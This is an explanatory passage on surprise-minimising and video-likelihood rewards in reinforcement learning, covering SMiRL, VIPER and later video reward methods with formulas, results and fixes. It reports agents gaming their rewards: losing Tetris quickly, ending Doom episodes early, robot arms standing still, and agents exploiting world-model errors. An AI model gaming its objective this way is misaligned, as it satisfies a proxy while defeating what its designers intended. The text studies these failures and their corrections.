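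Because the policy can see the density's parameters, it can take account of how its actions will affect later rewards. In Tetris, the density treats each square of the board separately. If θᵢ is the share of earlier states in which square i was full, and sᵢ is 1 when the square is full and 0 when it is empty, the reward is

Σ [sᵢ · log θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · log(1 − θᵢ)]

A square that was full 90% of the time contributes −0.11 when it is full again and −2.30 when it is empty. For continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, the density is a normal distribution for each measurement, and the reward is

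−Σ [log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)]

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation so far. If a measurement never changes, σᵢ approaches zero and the reward grows without limit, so the formula strongly favours staying still.

SMiRL produced useful behaviour because the test environments didn't let the agent stay still. In Tetris, new pieces keep falling, and the board becomes disordered unless the player clears rows. On a small board with three-square pieces, the agent learned to play almost perfectly, about as well as one rewarded for not losing. In two scenarios from the game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

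In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent had to pass through randomly placed doors to reach a safe room. Doing so meant accepting more surprise at first in return for much less later. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room, but it succeeded when given a bonus for visiting new places.

To identify suitable environments, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states reached by SMiRL, by random actions and by a method that seeks novelty. These are some of their estimates:

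| Environment | Novelty-seeking | Random actions | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
| Assault (Atari) | 193.1 | 181.8 | 124.9 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |

Keeping the board predictable in Tetris takes skill, because random play is nearly as disorderly as novelty-seeking. In Berzerk, random play is already almost as predictable as SMiRL's, so the agent has little reason to learn. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason, and warn that in static environments it may find trivial ways to keep entropy low. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good play in the other games either. In Assault, the agent was good at shooting ships but hid on the left of the screen.

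### Losing on purpose

Even in disruptive environments, SMiRL agents found ways to get reward without countering the disruptions. In Doom, they ended each episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state. In Tetris, they quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower and lost.

The total reward in the Tetris formula is a sum of log-probabilities, so a longer game can only lower it. This gives the agent an incentive to lose quickly, which is the counterpart of producing the empty string. Continually updating the scorer doesn't remove this incentive.

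Berseth and colleagues corrected both cases by fixing the length of episodes and making the Doom player invulnerable, so that episodes couldn't end early. In Tetris, a loss cleared the board but the episode continued with the same record, so the agent had to learn to eliminate rows. Fixed-length episodes also worked for the humanoid on the cliff and the pedestal, although a moving treadmill was harder.

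The researchers could also give the agent expectations in advance by putting chosen states in its record. For example, when the record began with a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its Tetris pieces to resemble that pattern.

### VIPER

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, take the expectations entirely from videos of experts. Their method, VIPER, trains a video model on these recordings, freezes it and rewards an agent for producing frames that the model finds probable. The reward is

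r = log p(next frame | recent frames) + β · exploration bonus

The model compresses each frame into a grid of discrete codes, and the first term adds up the log-probabilities of those codes. It needs no record of the experts' actions.

The bonus is there because the most probable video may look nothing like a typical expert video. If q is the distribution of the agent's videos and p that of the model, then

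−KL(q‖p) = average of log p(x) over q + entropy of q

Maximising both log-likelihood and entropy makes the agent match the experts' whole distribution, p, instead of seeking its mode. If the entropy has weight β and the agent can produce any distribution of videos, the optimal distribution is proportional to p^(1/β). This equals p at β = 1 and is more sharply peaked for smaller β.

Suppose that at some moment the experts wait 30% of the time and act 70% of the time, and that acting leads to one of 20 equally likely scenes. Each scene then has a probability of 3.5%, so waiting earns log 0.3 = −1.20 and acting earns log 0.035 = −3.35. Without an entropy bonus, the agent always waits, although the experts usually act. The bonus adds log 20 = 3.00 to acting, which raises its total to −0.36 and makes it better than waiting. Matching the experts' mixture earns the most, a total of zero.

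In practice, VIPER replaces this entropy with a bonus for reaching states that are unfamiliar or on which several prediction models disagree, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the agent will match the experts.

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks without using the tasks' own rewards. On 15 simulated control tasks, it performed almost as well as agents that had dense rewards and full information about the state. On seven Atari games, its performance approached that of agents trained on the score. On six robot-arm tasks, it did better than agents trained on the task reward, which was so sparse that they struggled to learn from it. In a test on the control tasks, behaviour collapsed when β was zero, and performance improved as β rose.

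### Agents that stopped moving

The dark room problem occurred in practice with VIPER's robot arms. When the video model used every frame, it assigned high likelihood to videos in which nothing moved, and the trained policies rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the arm barely moves between frames in the demonstrations, especially at the start, so repeating the last frame is almost always a good prediction. Using only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute the reward, made movement more visible and improved the results.

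Another kind of scorer had the same problem. It predicted a compressed representation of future frames and rewarded the agent when the actual frames were close to the prediction. Agents trained with it often ended up in a stationary pose that scored well. Escontrela and colleagues say this scorer is weak because it predicts only one future and becomes inaccurate after a few steps. They also expect agents to stay still on many tasks if the model scores each frame without context.

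These failures occurred even though the experts were moving, so training on active behaviour isn't enough to prevent idleness. Escontrela and colleagues warn that when the environment or the demonstrator is unpredictable, agents may prefer the states where the model's predictions are least uncertain.

Their preliminary check of the reward could easily have missed this problem. It compared expert videos with random ones and found that the video model assigned higher likelihood to the expert videos. A motionless agent resembles neither group, so a reward can pass this check and yet favour standing still.

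### Later video rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) extends VIPER to agents that look different from the experts by translating each frame into the experts' visual style before scoring it. This outperformed the alternatives on most tasks. Ordinary VIPER worked fairly well when the agent's colour changed but failed when the agent had a thicker body. The exploration bonus was useful overall. Removing it badly hurt performance on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, but helped on others.

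Other methods replace the likelihood. *Diffusion Reward* (2023) uses conditional entropy, which measures how much the model's predicted futures vary, and gives more reward when they vary less. A motionless scene could still score well, but the full reward also includes an exploration bonus and the task's own sparse reward. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates a video of the goal and rewards the agent for resembling it. The agent gets reward for standing still only if that looks like progress towards the goal, although it could still be rewarded for a superficial resemblance.

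The clearest recent fix is in *PAVXploreRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a video generator to show the results of a robot's actions. The generator is the policy. A second model predicts a compressed representation of the outcome, and the reward is minus the distance between this prediction and the generated video. Wang and colleagues found that this reward tends to favour static videos of good quality, so they subtract 0.8 times the reward computed for an imagined robot that does nothing.

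For example, suppose a still video is at distance 0.30 from the prediction for the real actions and 0.10 from the prediction for no action, while an imperfect moving video is at distances 0.35 and 0.40 from the same two predictions. The still video scores higher under the original reward (−0.30 against −0.35), but the moving video scores higher under the corrected one (−0.03 against −0.22). Because the weight is below 1, a video that exactly matches the prediction for the real actions still scores highest.

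After 1,000 training steps, the average distance from the prediction was 0.373 with the correction and 0.409 without it, compared with 0.379 before reinforcement learning. The error in the amount of movement was also smaller with the correction, at 0.310 against 0.328. These results support the correction, but they measure accuracy, not how often the uncorrected videos stood still.

Static videos don't always score best. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested a related model on 192 videos of physical events and found that versions repeating a single frame had a higher average prediction error than the originals. The model could use information from the frames it was predicting, and nobody was optimising the videos, so the result doesn't rule out the preference that Wang and colleagues found. Some lasting changes in appearance lowered the error,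 which suggests another way to raise such a reward without improving behaviour.

Some developers use a video model to generate the agent's observations as well as its rewards, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). The agent can then also exploit the video model's mistakes about what its actions would do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, though agents that plan only a limited number of steps ahead can avoid a relaxed form of it.
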